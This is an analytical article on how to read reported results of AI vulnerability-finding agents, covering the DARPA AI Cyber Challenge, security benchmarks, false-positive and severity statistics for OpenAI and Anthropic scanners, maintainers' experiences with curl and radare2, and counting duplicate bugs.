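*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, held in August 2025. Seven of the original 42 teams remained. Their systems, which combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools, ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The scored part used 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and ten in Java, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that no language model could have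 seen them in training.

Carney, the programme's manager, gave the number of planted flaws as 70 when he presented the results in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. A correction to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later reduced it to 63.

| | As first announced | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws planted | 70 | 63 |
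| Found by at least one team | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

Recall therefore rose by nine points without any system finding another flaw. DARPA said only that the competition's administrator had reviewed the count. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers left five of the 53 challenges out of the scoring, which might account for the seven missing flaws. DARPA's announcement also contains a smaller error. It says the teams patched 68% of the *identified* flaws, but they patched 43 of 54, or 80%. The 68% is the share of all the planted flaws that they patched.

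The 86% also has a 95% interval of 75% to 92%, because it is based on only 63 flaws, and the interval should be wider still because three projects contained 28 of them. The figure combines the results of seven systems, whereas a customer normally runs one. Trail of Bits, which came second, found 28 flaws and patched 19 (Trail of Bits, 2025), so its system alone found at most 44% of the planted flaws. Even this may not be a good measure of the system's skill, because it scored little after the third of seven phases. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely cause was a very large project that needed about a terabyte of disk space.

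Zhang and colleagues also measured a baseline, which OpenAI's 92% lacks. They ran ordinary fuzzers without a language model three times on the same challenges, under laboratory conditions, and found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The organisers had made some of the flaws easy on purpose, to test how the systems wrote patches and recognised duplicates. Of the 29 flaws that the fuzzers missed, the seven systems together found 22. In 15 of those 22 cases, the system was told which recent change to the code contained the flaw, so it did not have to search the whole repository.

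Some of the planted flaws were not very realistic. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, described the six that the organisers had added to it. Three were in code for invented network protocols, one of them called "totallyfineprotocl". In another, the code copied part of a web server's reply into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. The developer considered the flaws "rather straight forward" and suspected that many modern tools would find them, though he had not looked closely at the other projects.

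Yet according to Zhang and colleagues, no team scored on two of the six. Teams got credit for a flaw only if they submitted an input that triggered it. To trigger these two, a system had to work backwards through several steps of encoding or encryption. A flaw can be easy to see in the source code and still be hard to trigger, so a test's difficulty depends on the proof it requires as well as on the flaws in it.

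The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 of these, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

A buyer cannot judge how good Aardvark is from the competition's results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave the teams technical support and model credits, but none of them was a finalist. The analysis is also not entirely independent, because Zhang's co-authors include members of the winning team and of the company that organised the contest. But the scores come from the organisers' records, not the teams' own claims.

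### What the public benchmarks measure

AI developers now often report scores on standard benchmarks. It would be easy to read these as updates of OpenAI's 92%, but they measure different things:

| Test | What the agent knows about the flaw | What counts as success | A reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's golden repositories | Not published | Not published | Aardvark: 92% |
| CyberGym | A description | A crash in the old version but not the repaired one | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% |
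| SEC-bench Pro | Where to look, the type of flaw and the expected error | A crash caused by the right flaw | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 69.8% |
| Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test | It has to find a flaw itself | A crash, or better, a working exploit | Claude Mythos 5: crashes 80% of the time |

A CyberGym description can help an agent a lot. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the agent learns from the description which function contains the flaw and that a certain part of an image file has to be shorter than five bytes. Building a valid image file with that defect still takes skill. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with the descriptions and 3.5% without them.

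Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so even a perfect agent would score only about 95%. This fits with Wang and colleagues' check of 300 items, in which their filter for informative descriptions was right 96% of the time. Epoch AI suspects that the practical limit is lower, because the instructions do not make it clear that only the described flaw counts. It notes Anthropic's report that the best models crash the program in at least 95% of the tasks if any flaw counts. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6% may therefore be close to the highest achievable score, and the benchmark is no longer much use for telling the best models apart.

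SEC-bench Pro is closer to a search for flaws. The agent is told which source files to examine and what type of flaw to look for, but not the cause or exact location. It has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it is not allowed to use a fuzzer. This is still easier than an ordinary audit, where the agent wouldn't know whether the files contained a flaw.

Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks overall, but the results varied a great deal between projects:

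| Project | Flaws | Solved by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 137 | 77.4% |
| V8 | 103 | 47.6% |
| SpiderMonkey | 104 | 44.2% |

The gap between Linux and SpiderMonkey is 33 points, while the gap between GPT-5.5 and the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber in OpenAI's own tests was less than seven. The choice of repositories can matter far more than the choice of model. OpenAI also reported 63.1% for GPT-5.5, almost five points above Lee and colleagues' figure for the same model. OpenAI did not explain the difference in its announcement, and it could come from the harness, the time limit or chance.

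The time limit has a large effect on some agents. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 22% of the V8 flaws, but it ran out of time on 67 of the 103 tasks and solved 61% of those it finished.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test is private. According to Epoch AI, a model has to find a vulnerability in source code and then try to exploit it, with a crash as the lowest level of success. Mythos 5 caused a crash 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%. Epoch AI thinks the test may be the closest thing to a vulnerability-finding benchmark that the best models have not already mastered. But the crash rate doesn't measure recall, the share of a program's flaws that a model finds, because a model could crash a program every time by finding one easy flaw and missing twenty others.

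Researchers can measure recall on public data if they withhold the descriptions of the flaws. *Antiproof* (2026), which presents a vulnerability-finding system of that name, does this with BountyBench, a set of real flaws in 25 open-source projects for which companies had paid rewards. The paper avoids CyberGym because it supplies descriptions and covers mainly memory errors. The system gets the old version of a project and writes reports, and a report counts if it describes the listed flaw. The highest earlier detection rate that the paper cites is 20%, for Co-RedTeam running on Gemini 3 Pro. A recall test on real flaws can therefore be hard enough for a good system to fail most of it. Aardvark's 92% could still be right, since it comes from a different agent and different flaws.

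### What to ask about a test set

Five facts would let a reader judge most of these problems. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge and the makers of CyberGym have made nearly all of them public:

| Question | AI Cyber Challenge final | CyberGym | OpenAI's golden repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the testers select the repositories and flaws? | Important infrastructure and health-care software; flaws mostly modelled on old ones | Flaws from OSS-Fuzz with a clear description and a working proof of concept | Not published |
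| Did the flaws become public before the model's training cutoff? | Mostly not, because they were new | Mostly yes for the models of 2025; the flaws date from 2017 to April 2025 | Not published |
| Which languages, and how much code? | C and Java; 16,000 to 4.9 million lines | Mainly C and C++; a median of 387,491 lines | Not published |
| Who planted the flaws? | The organisers | Nobody; all are natural | Not published |
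| Did the developers tune the agent on the same flaws? | No; practice rounds used a separate set | Possible, because the benchmark is public | Not published |

OpenAI could answer all five questions without naming any repositories, so the need to keep a test set secret does not explain the last column. The dates would be especially easy to use. If OpenAI gave the number of known flaws that became public after GPT-5's training cutoff, and Aardvark's recall on them, readers could see how well the agent did on flaws it could not have remembered.

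## False positives and overstated severity

An agent can find nearly every flaw in a codebase and still send its users mostly false alarms, because most code is clean. By OpenAI's figure, 1.2% of commits introduce a bug, so 10,000 commits include about 120 that do and 9,880 clean ones. Suppose that all 120 contain vulnerabilities and that an agent finds 92% of them, as Aardvark did in OpenAI's test, but also wrongly flags 5% of the clean commits (an invented figure, since OpenAI has not published one). The agent then makes about 110 correct reports and 494 wrong ones, a precision of 18%.

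The same sum works for any agent. Here *b* is the share of commits that contain a vulnerability (the base rate), *r* is the recall and *f* is the strict false positive rate:

```
precision  =  b × r / ( b × r + (1 − b) × f )
           =  0.012 × 0.92 / ( 0.012 × 0.92 + 0.988 × 0.05 )
           =  18%
```

Clean commits outnumber bad ones by 82 to 1, so even a small *f* produces a lot of false alarms:

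| Clean commits flagged | Correct reports | False alarms | Precision | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 110 | 494 | 18% | 201 hours |
| 2.5% | 110 | 247 | 31% | 119 hours |
| 1% | 110 | 99 | 53% | 70 hours |
| 0.1% | 110 | 10 | 92% | 40 hours |

The last column allows 20 minutes per report. *Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security vendor Xint usually needs 15 to 20 minutes to test one of its tool's findings. Halving the false alarms from 494 to 247 saves the team about 82 hours, but more than two-thirds of the reports are still wrong. To get nine in ten reports right, the agent could flag only about one in 800 clean commits.

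These numbers overstate the agent's precision, because OpenAI's 1.2% refers to all bugs, many of which have no effect on security. If one bug in ten is a vulnerability, the 10,000 commits contain only 12. An agent with the same recall and a 5% false positive rate would find 11 of them and raise about 499 false alarms, for a precision of 2%.

During its beta, Codex Security reported about one critical or high-severity finding per 106 commits. Even if every one was wrong, it raised serious false alarms on no more than about 1% of clean commits. OpenAI noted that critical issues appeared in under 0.1% of commits and took this as a sign that the agent keeps noise down. Reviewers did receive few critical reports relative to the number of commits, but precision depends on how many of the 792 critical findings were real, which OpenAI did not publish.

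### A reduction with no starting level

Instead, OpenAI described how much Codex Security had improved. False positive rates "on detections" had fallen by more than 50% across all repositories, and noise had fallen by 84% in one case. Without a starting level, a reader can't turn either figure into a precision. The 50% is also ambiguous, because OpenAI did not say which kind of false positive rate it meant. Here is what a fall of exactly half would do under each meaning, if recall and the base rate stayed the same:

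| Wrong reports before | After halving the share of reports that are wrong | After halving the share of clean commits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 4% | 2% | 2% |

The words "on detections" suggest that OpenAI meant the share of reports that are wrong. The difference matters most for an agent that started out with a high share of false positives. This is quite possible, since false positives can make up more than 80% of what traditional scanners report, according to Leano. If that share fell from 80% to 40%, a customer would notice a large improvement but still have to check every report.

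"Noise" is even vaguer, because it may cover correct reports of trivial bugs as well as wrong reports. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to spare users "the noise of insignificant bugs". An 84% cut could take a repository from 1,000 unwanted reports to 160, or from 25 to 4. The figure also comes from a single repository, which was presumably not OpenAI's worst result.

Greater caution about what to report could also explain some of the improvement. Suppose the agent in the first example halves its false alarms to 247, but its recall drops from 92% to 60%. Its precision still rises from 18% to 23%, but it now misses 48 of the 120 vulnerabilities instead of about 10. A reader can't rule this out without a recall figure from the same period.

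According to Anthropic, Cloudflare, one of its Glasswing partners, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give either rate.

Xint's claim is easier to judge because the company gives counts. It says that fewer than 25% of its tool's serious findings are wrong. To check this, its researchers tried to trigger each finding that the tool rated most severe. They could not trigger 3 of 17 in OpenSSL, 4 of 21 in Ghostscript and 6 of 27 in Postgres. The total is 13 of 65, or 20%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 31%, so the true rate could be somewhat above 25%.

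Xint's method has two weaknesses. The researchers tested only 17 of the 411 possible flaws that the tool flagged in OpenSSL, and those results are weak evidence about the other 394. Leano acknowledges that false positives may be more or less common at lower severities. The method also counts a finding as false whenever the researcher fails to trigger it, although some real flaws are hard to trigger.

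### What Anthropic's 94.2% counts

Anthropic also publishes its counts, which are far larger. Its "true positive rate" of 94.2% is based on 6,376 reviews, so chance could have moved the result by only about half a percentage point either way. The harder questions are what the outside security firms counted as a true positive and which candidates they saw.

Anthropic defines true positives generously. It includes real flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model or affect code that an attacker can't normally reach. Anthropic explains that the firms give their verdict before the maintainer has seen the report, so they can't know what the maintainer will decide. It adds that the firms sometimes make mistakes. It calls the number of true positives only "one proxy for impact" and considers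 the number of patches more reliable, though patches take longer to arrive.

A smaller test shows how much duplicates alone can reduce the share of useful findings. Before launching its OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up, Anthropic had penetration testers assess 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The true positive rate by the dashboard's definition was 99% (96 of 97), but 88% of the findings (interval 80% to 93%) gave a maintainer something new and worth reporting.

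The confirmation rate on the dashboard has risen over time. By May 2026, the firms had confirmed 1,726 of 1,900 candidates, or 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Unless Anthropic has since revised those counts, the firms then confirmed 4,283 of the next 4,476, or 95.7%. Newer models may have made fewer mistakes, or Anthropic may have sent the firms stronger candidates.

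Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questioned the rate when it stood at 91.4%, because Anthropic's public ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because fixes take longer than withdrawals and a withdrawn entry may still describe a real flaw. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and publishes a new fingerprint.

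### The candidates that nobody outside has reviewed

The share of all 37,966 candidates that are valid depends almost entirely on an assumption about the 31,590 that the firms had not reviewed by 2 November:

| Assumption about the 31,590 | Valid candidates in total | Share of all 37,966 |
|---|---|---|
| None is valid | 6,009 | 16% |
| They are valid half as often as the reviewed ones | about 20,900 | 55% |
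| They are valid as often as the reviewed ones | about 35,800 | 94% |
| All are valid | 37,599 | 99% |

Neither extreme is plausible, but the reviews don't rule out anything in between. The backlog is also growing. In early October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidates, or about a fifth, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By early November, the reviewed share had fallen to a sixth.

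The 94% row is not a fair estimate for all candidates, because Anthropic gives priority in review to those that look critical or high. In the figures for May, Claude had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates high or critical, and Anthropic reported that 1,752 of these had been assessed, nearly all by the outside firms. The firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates in all, so only about 150 of those can have had a lower rating. Reviewers had therefore looked at 28% of the candidates rated high or critical and about 1% of the rest.

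Help Net Security reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, concluded from the same data that the 90.8% might describe only the best candidates. The bias could go in either direction. Claude may have better evidence, such as a working exploit, for the flaws it rates as severe. But a dramatic claim may also be more likely than a modest one to rest on a misunderstanding.

Anthropic could answer the question by having the firms review 400 candidates drawn at random from the backlog. The resulting rate would be within about five percentage points of the true rate for the whole backlog. This would add about 6% to the number of reviews the firms have already done.

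Anthropic's best-known extrapolation has the same gap. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates that Claude rated high or critical, and had confirmed 1,094 of them (62.4%) as both real and high or critical in severity. Anthropic applied this share to all 6,202 and concluded that Mythos Preview was on track to have surfaced "nearly 3,900" serious vulnerabilities in open-source code, even if it found nothing more.

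The arithmetic is right (62.4% of 6,202 is 3,873), but the estimate assumes that the 4,450 unassessed candidates resemble the assessed ones. If none of them were serious, the total would be 1,094. It would be about 2,480 if they were serious half as often as the assessed ones, and 5,544 if all of them were. The estimate also leaves out any candidates that Claude rated medium or low but reviewers would have rated higher, and it may count some flaws that were already known. A more careful claim would be that reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws and that there were probably a few thousand in all.

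### Two maintainers' experiences

Maintainers who receive unreviewed findings provide some evidence about them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as a fast track that sends projects the model's reports without waiting for human review. Two projects that joined in October 2026, curl and radare2, have published their results, and curl had already received a report from Mythos Preview in May.

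Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes the first scan in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Someone with access to the model ran it on 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent Stenberg a report listing five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours' work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned. The team judged the remaining one "just a bug".

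Epoch AI counts all four rejected findings as false positives. That is reasonable if the question is whether they were vulnerabilities, but one of them led the team to a real mistake in the code. One success in five is a precision of 20%, with an interval of 4% to 62%, so the tool could be poor or fairly good. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found "barely any false positives" among them.

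The radare2 project had a very different experience. Radare2 is a toolkit for taking apart and studying compiled programs, with more than a million lines of code and a single main maintainer, who writes as pancake. Within a few weeks of signing up, pancake received 372 reports from OSS Scanner. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) writes that each report included a way to reproduce the problem and that tests of every report found no false positives.

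OSS Scanner's results on curl suggest that the agent had not improved from 20% precision to 100% in six months. On 5 November, it emailed the curl project to report 45 security vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be just bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

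| | curl, May 2026 | curl, November 2026 | radare2, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 | 372 |
| Vulnerabilities, according to the project | 1 | 5 | No count published |
| Real bugs without a security effect | 1 | 36 | No count published |
| Neither | 3 | 4 | None spotted |
| Reports that described a real defect | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Reports that described a vulnerability | 20% | 11% | Not known |

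The curl and radare2 results differ mostly because the maintainers answered different questions. The radare2 maintainer tested whether the reported problems were real. The curl team also assessed whether each problem mattered for security. About 91% of the problems reported in curl were real, as were all of those reported in radare2. A reader who saw only the headline numbers, five confirmed out of 45 for curl and no false positives in 372 for radare2, would think that the scanner had failed in curl and worked in radare2.

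The 91% is also close to Anthropic's 94.2%, which includes real bugs that fall outside a project's threat model. The curl result is therefore consistent with Anthropic's rate, and suggests that more than 90% of reports can be real bugs even when a strict project accepts very few of them as vulnerabilities. It also suggests that unreviewed findings from the autumn's models are mostly real defects, though two projects are far too few to establish this for the whole backlog.

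### Why the results differ

The November scanner probably used a newer model than the May scan of curl, but Anthropic does not seem to have said which, and the harness also changed. According to a note in the May report, subagents read the files in parallel, and the main session then rechecked each finding by reading the source again. OSS Scanner goes further and, according to pancake, builds the program with AddressSanitizer (a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory), runs it, and writes an input that reproduces each flaw.

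A working trigger removes one large class of mistakes. An agent that misreads the code may believe that a list has room for 22 items when it has room for 30, but its attempt to overflow the list with a 23rd item will fail. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits partly explains why some users reported few false positives, and that this may be a bigger practical gain than any improvement in finding flaws. Triggers also save reviewers time. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that when a report includes a real exploit, an engineer can verify it right away.

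But a trigger does not prove that an attacker could use the flaw. Here is an invented example:

```c
/* Documentation: "out" must have room for at least 64 bytes. */
void format_name(char *out, const char *name);

char small[8];
format_name(small, "a name longer than eight bytes");   /* crashes */
```

AddressSanitizer would correctly report a write outside `small`, and an agent could present the crash as proof of a vulnerability in `format_name`. But the mistake is in the test, which ignores the documentation. The flaw matters only if a real program makes the same mistake with a name that an attacker controls. The three false positives in curl's May report were of this general kind, since the documentation already covered the reported behaviour.

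Earlier audits also lower precision, because they reduce the base rate of flaws. If an agent raises four false alarms in a codebase with 100 flaws that it can find, its precision is 96%. If earlier tools have already removed 99 of those flaws and the agent still raises four false alarms, its precision is 20%. Curl, for example, had already gone through years of fuzzing and ordinary code analysis by May, and AI tools including OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. The Mythos report warned that new findings in curl's most-used code were unlikely.

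This can't be the whole explanation, because people had also searched radare2 thoroughly. Its maintainer had used fuzzing and code analysis for years, and had fixed everything that OpenAI's tools found earlier in 2026. But radare2 is more than five times as large as the code that Mythos scanned in curl, and one person maintains it as a hobby, so more flaws may well have survived.

Finally, projects define vulnerabilities differently, and a project can change its own definition. The curl team has raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so far-fetched problems now count as bugs. Some of the 36 "just bugs" might have been vulnerabilities under the older rules, so the fall from 20% in May to 11% in November is weak evidence about the scanner. Still, Stenberg doesn't attribute the result to the new rules alone. About 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier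 in 2026 were just bugs, compared with 80% of OSS Scanner's, and Stenberg concludes that the scanner's reports are of high quality but that it is "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

Maintainers can reduce this problem by telling the scanner what their project considers a threat. Pogorelec reports that they can specify which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. The radare2 maintainer used a prompt written with GPT-6.1 to do this and thinks it helped. Precision in a well-configured scan may therefore be higher than a new user would get with the default settings.

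### Severity as a second error

A finding can be real and still waste a team's time if the agent has called it critical and it is minor. In Anthropic's reviews up to May 2026, this happened about three times as often as an outright false positive. Anthropic's figures for the 1,752 assessed candidates that Claude had rated high or critical break down like this:

| Reviewers' verdict | Candidates | Share |
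|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

The true positive rate for this group was 90.6%, but anyone who relied on it alone would have missed the larger error. A team that works through the most urgent reports first would find it more useful to know what share of the findings a tool rates as serious are both real and serious.

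Even "high or critical" hides something, because it puts two levels together. Echo looked at 27 flaws with CVEs among Anthropic's published advisories and compared Claude's ratings with those from independent scoring and the projects' maintainers. Help Net Security gives the results:

| Severity | Claude's rating | Rating by others |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
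| Low | 0 | 2 |

The number of flaws rated high or critical fell moderately, from 23 to 17, but only one of the eight critical ratings stayed critical. Claude's rating differed from the later one for 14 of the 27 flaws. It was too high for 13 of these and too low for one, a flaw in jq, a command-line tool for JSON data. Random errors would have been split much more evenly, so Claude seems to have had a tendency to overrate severity, which is at least easier to allow for than random error.

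By September 2026, more maintainers had rated the flaws in Anthropic's ledger. Garrity compared the findings for which the ledger showed both Claude's rating and a maintainer's. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

These two percentages imply that the maintainers agreed with between 47% and 56% of Claude's serious ratings. Suppose Claude rated 915 of 1,000 findings high or critical, and the maintainers rated 513 that way. Agreement is highest, at 56%, if all 513 were among Claude's 915. It is lowest if the 513 included all 85 findings that Claude had rated lower, which leaves 428 of the 915, or 47%. By comparison, the reviewers in May agreed with 69% of the serious ratings on flaws they had confirmed as real.

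The choice of rater therefore changes the May projection. If 90.6% of the 6,202 candidates are real and maintainers would accept 47% to 56% of those as high or critical, the total is about 2,600 to 3,150 rather than nearly 3,900. Even this may be too high, because maintainers usually give a rating when they publish an advisory, and they may not publish one for a minor flaw.

Some of Anthropic's published counts still include severity ratings that only Claude has made. In May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers. That estimate included 175 flaws that it had reported without a review, and for these it used Claude's own rating unless a better one was available. If reviewers had confirmed 62.4% of the 175, the total would have been about 464. Anthropic did not say who rated the vulnerabilities in its headline figure of more than ten thousand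 serious vulnerabilities found by its partners.

### Why raters disagree

A severity rating is a judgement about how much harm an attacker could do and how easily. The usual method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. Small changes in the answers can move a flaw across two levels. In these examples, which use version 3.1 of the system, the attacker works over a network and needs no special conditions or help from a user:

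| What the attacker must already have | What the attacker gains | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full control | 9.8 | Critical |
| An administrator's credentials | Full control | 7.2 | High |
| An administrator's credentials | Permission to read all data, but not change it | 4.9 | Medium |

The flawed code may be identical in all three cases. Whether the attacker needs an administrator's credentials often depends on other parts of the system or on how people set it up, and an agent that has read only the source code may not have that information.

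Help Net Security describes two of Echo's cases that fit this pattern. Claude rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as critical because an attacker could control other users' tasks. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3, which is low. The attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only tasks they knew about. Claude also rated a flaw in MinIO, a storage system, as critical, while an outside firm rated it high and MinIO rated it medium. The attack requires a token with full administrative rights and gives only read access.

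In both cases the maintainers knew something about the preconditions that Claude had missed or given too little weight. This is a good reason to prefer maintainers' ratings, but maintainers also have an incentive to rate flaws lower, because a critical flaw embarrasses their project and may force an emergency release. A company that sells a vulnerability-finding agent benefits when the flaws look serious. The outside firms have less at stake in any one flaw, although Anthropic engages them. A reader can be fairly confident about a flaw's severity when all three ratings agree.

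Garrity suspects that Claude made a generic judgement and would have done better with instructions from someone who specialises in severity. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check this, because the ledger gives only the severity level, not the CVSS answers behind it. If Anthropic published those answers, readers could see whether Claude usually misjudges the attacker's starting position, the damage or something else.

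In March 2026, OpenAI also reported that it had cut the rate of Codex Security findings with over-reported severity by more than 90%, but it didn't give the starting rate. If half of the findings had been overrated before, fewer than 5% would be now, which would be much better than Claude's record in any of these comparisons. OpenAI also didn't say whose ratings it had treated as correct, which matters because raters can disagree. Claude's critical rating of MinIO's flaw was one level too high by the outside firm's standard and two levels too high by the maintainers'.

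## Duplicate findings and how to count distinct bugs

A finding can be real and correctly rated but add nothing to the number of known flaws, because another report already describes the same flaw. This was true of 11 of the 97 findings in Anthropic's test of OSS Scanner. Duplicates matter most for totals, which make up most of what the developers publish.

A finding can be a duplicate in four ways, shown here with the NSS flaw (23 extensions in a list with room for 22):

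| Kind of duplicate | Example | What someone needs in order to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The agent reports the flaw on Monday and again on Thursday | The agent's own earlier reports |
| Several crashes, one cause | The extra extension crashes the browser in two different places | An understanding of the cause |
| Already known | A maintainer raised the limit last month | The project's history and its private reports |
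| Simultaneous discovery | Another researcher reports the flaw in the same week | Other people's unpublished reports |

Repeated runs and shared causes inflate the number of flaws an agent seems to have found. But if the agent finds a flaw that is already known, or that somebody else finds in the same week, it still counts towards the agent's recall, although the maintainer learns nothing new.

Repeated runs can produce many duplicates. The agent in the earlier example, with a 40% chance of finding each flaw, would make about 200 correct findings in five independent runs on 100 flaws, but only about 92 would be distinct. The extra runs can still be worthwhile. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. For most models, the three runs together found substantially more vulnerabilities than a single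 run did.

### One program, three totals

Suppose an agent sends malformed packets to an invented program and gets four crashes, each in a different function:

```c
char name[64], city[64];
int  scores[10];

memcpy(name, p->text, p->length);   /* crash A: length may be over 64 */
memcpy(city, p->text, p->length);   /* crash B: length may be over 64 */
scores[p->index] = 1;               /* crash C: index may be over 9 */
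print(scores[p->index]);            /* crash D: index may be over 9 */
```

A maintainer repairs the program with a single commit that rejects bad packets when they arrive:

```c
if (p->length > 64 || p->index > 9) reject(p);
```

| Counting by | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Crash location | A; B; C; D | 4 |
| Cause | A and B (unchecked length); C and D (unchecked index) | 2 |
| Fix | A, B, C and D | 1 |

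Counting by cause comes closest to what most people mean by a vulnerability, but it takes judgement. Someone could argue that there is only one cause here, which is that the program doesn't validate the packets it receives.

Crash locations are the easiest to compare automatically, but counting them can overcount or undercount bugs. In this example, two causes produce four crash locations. If the program did all its copying in one shared function, A and B would crash in the same place, and so would any unrelated overflow. Outsiders can easily count fixes once they exist, but the total depends on the maintainer's habits, and another maintainer might have repaired the four lines in four commits.

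Some Linux flaws from spring 2026 show the same problem. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* treats Dirty Frag and Copy Fail 2 as two vulnerabilities. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) groups both with a third, Fragnesia, in one row that lists two CVEs. The three names could therefore be counted as one, two or three bugs. Matching such reports automatically is hard enough that it is one of the three subjects of Wu's doctoral dissertation, *Hardening the Fuzzing Ecosystem* (2025).

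### Anthropic's correction

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard showed lower totals than a month earlier for findings reported to maintainers, findings acknowledged by maintainers, and findings Anthropic had reported directly. Anthropic (2026) explains that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, so it stopped counting them, along with some findings it had withdrawn. The corrected totals are 5,087 reports and 3,635 acknowledgements.

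The explanation does not include the number of duplicates. Readers cannot work it out by comparing the October and November totals, because Anthropic may have sent new reports in between. For example, if Anthropic sent 400 new reports and the total fell by 100, it must have removed 500.

The duplicates were probably most common among the direct reports, which no outside firm had reviewed, because the overall total combines reviewed and direct reports and only the number of direct reports fell. The duplicates also seem to have made extra work for maintainers, since the fall in acknowledgements suggests that maintainers had replied to several reports of the same flaw.

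A low count of duplicates may only mean that nobody has looked for them yet. Around the start of September, Garrity counted two entries marked as duplicates among the 2,736 in Anthropic's ledger. Two months later, Anthropic had found "many" duplicates. Anthropic also uses the label only for repeats of its own findings. If someone else had already reported the issue, Anthropic may withdraw the entry instead. The ledger had 245 withdrawn entries in September, but Anthropic withdraws entries for other reasons too.

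Outsiders cannot search for duplicates among flaws still kept secret. The fingerprint Anthropic publishes for each one is computed from the finding's identifier, its creation time and the text of its description, so two reports of the same flaw have completely different fingerprints.

The 37,966 candidates almost certainly also include duplicates. Anthropic defines a candidate as any "distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis" before any triage. By that definition, the four crashes in the invented program would count as four candidates.

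Flaws that someone has already fixed are easier to trace. Garrity found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If all 18 were among the 202 findings that the ledger then showed as fixed, they made up about 9% of that total. Garrity blames the delay in reporting and expects more such cases as the backlog ages. By November, Anthropic had reported only 13% of its candidates, so maintainers could still patch many of the others before Anthropic reports them.

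### When several people find the same flaw

When researchers find the same flaw independently, one of them can make it public before another planned to, as happened with Dirty Frag. According to iTnews, Hyunwoo Kim reported the flaw to the Linux security team, and the details were to stay secret until 12 May 2026. On 7 May, an unrelated third party broke the embargo. Kim then disclosed the flaw, although some patches were not ready.

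AI tools make such collisions more likely because many people can run similar models on the same code. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, warned that "because you found it with AI, 100 other people also found it with AI" (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, The Register). He no longer wants people to send flaws found by AI to a private list, because reporters there cannot see each other's reports and so duplicate even more work.

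Christopher Robinson, chief security architect at the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, told Vaughan-Nichols that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates. In the quoted remark, Robinson doesn't say what period the figure covers or how it was measured, and he doesn't distinguish between kinds of duplicate, so it is best read as an experienced person's estimate. If it is about right, 100 reports describe about 70 different flaws.

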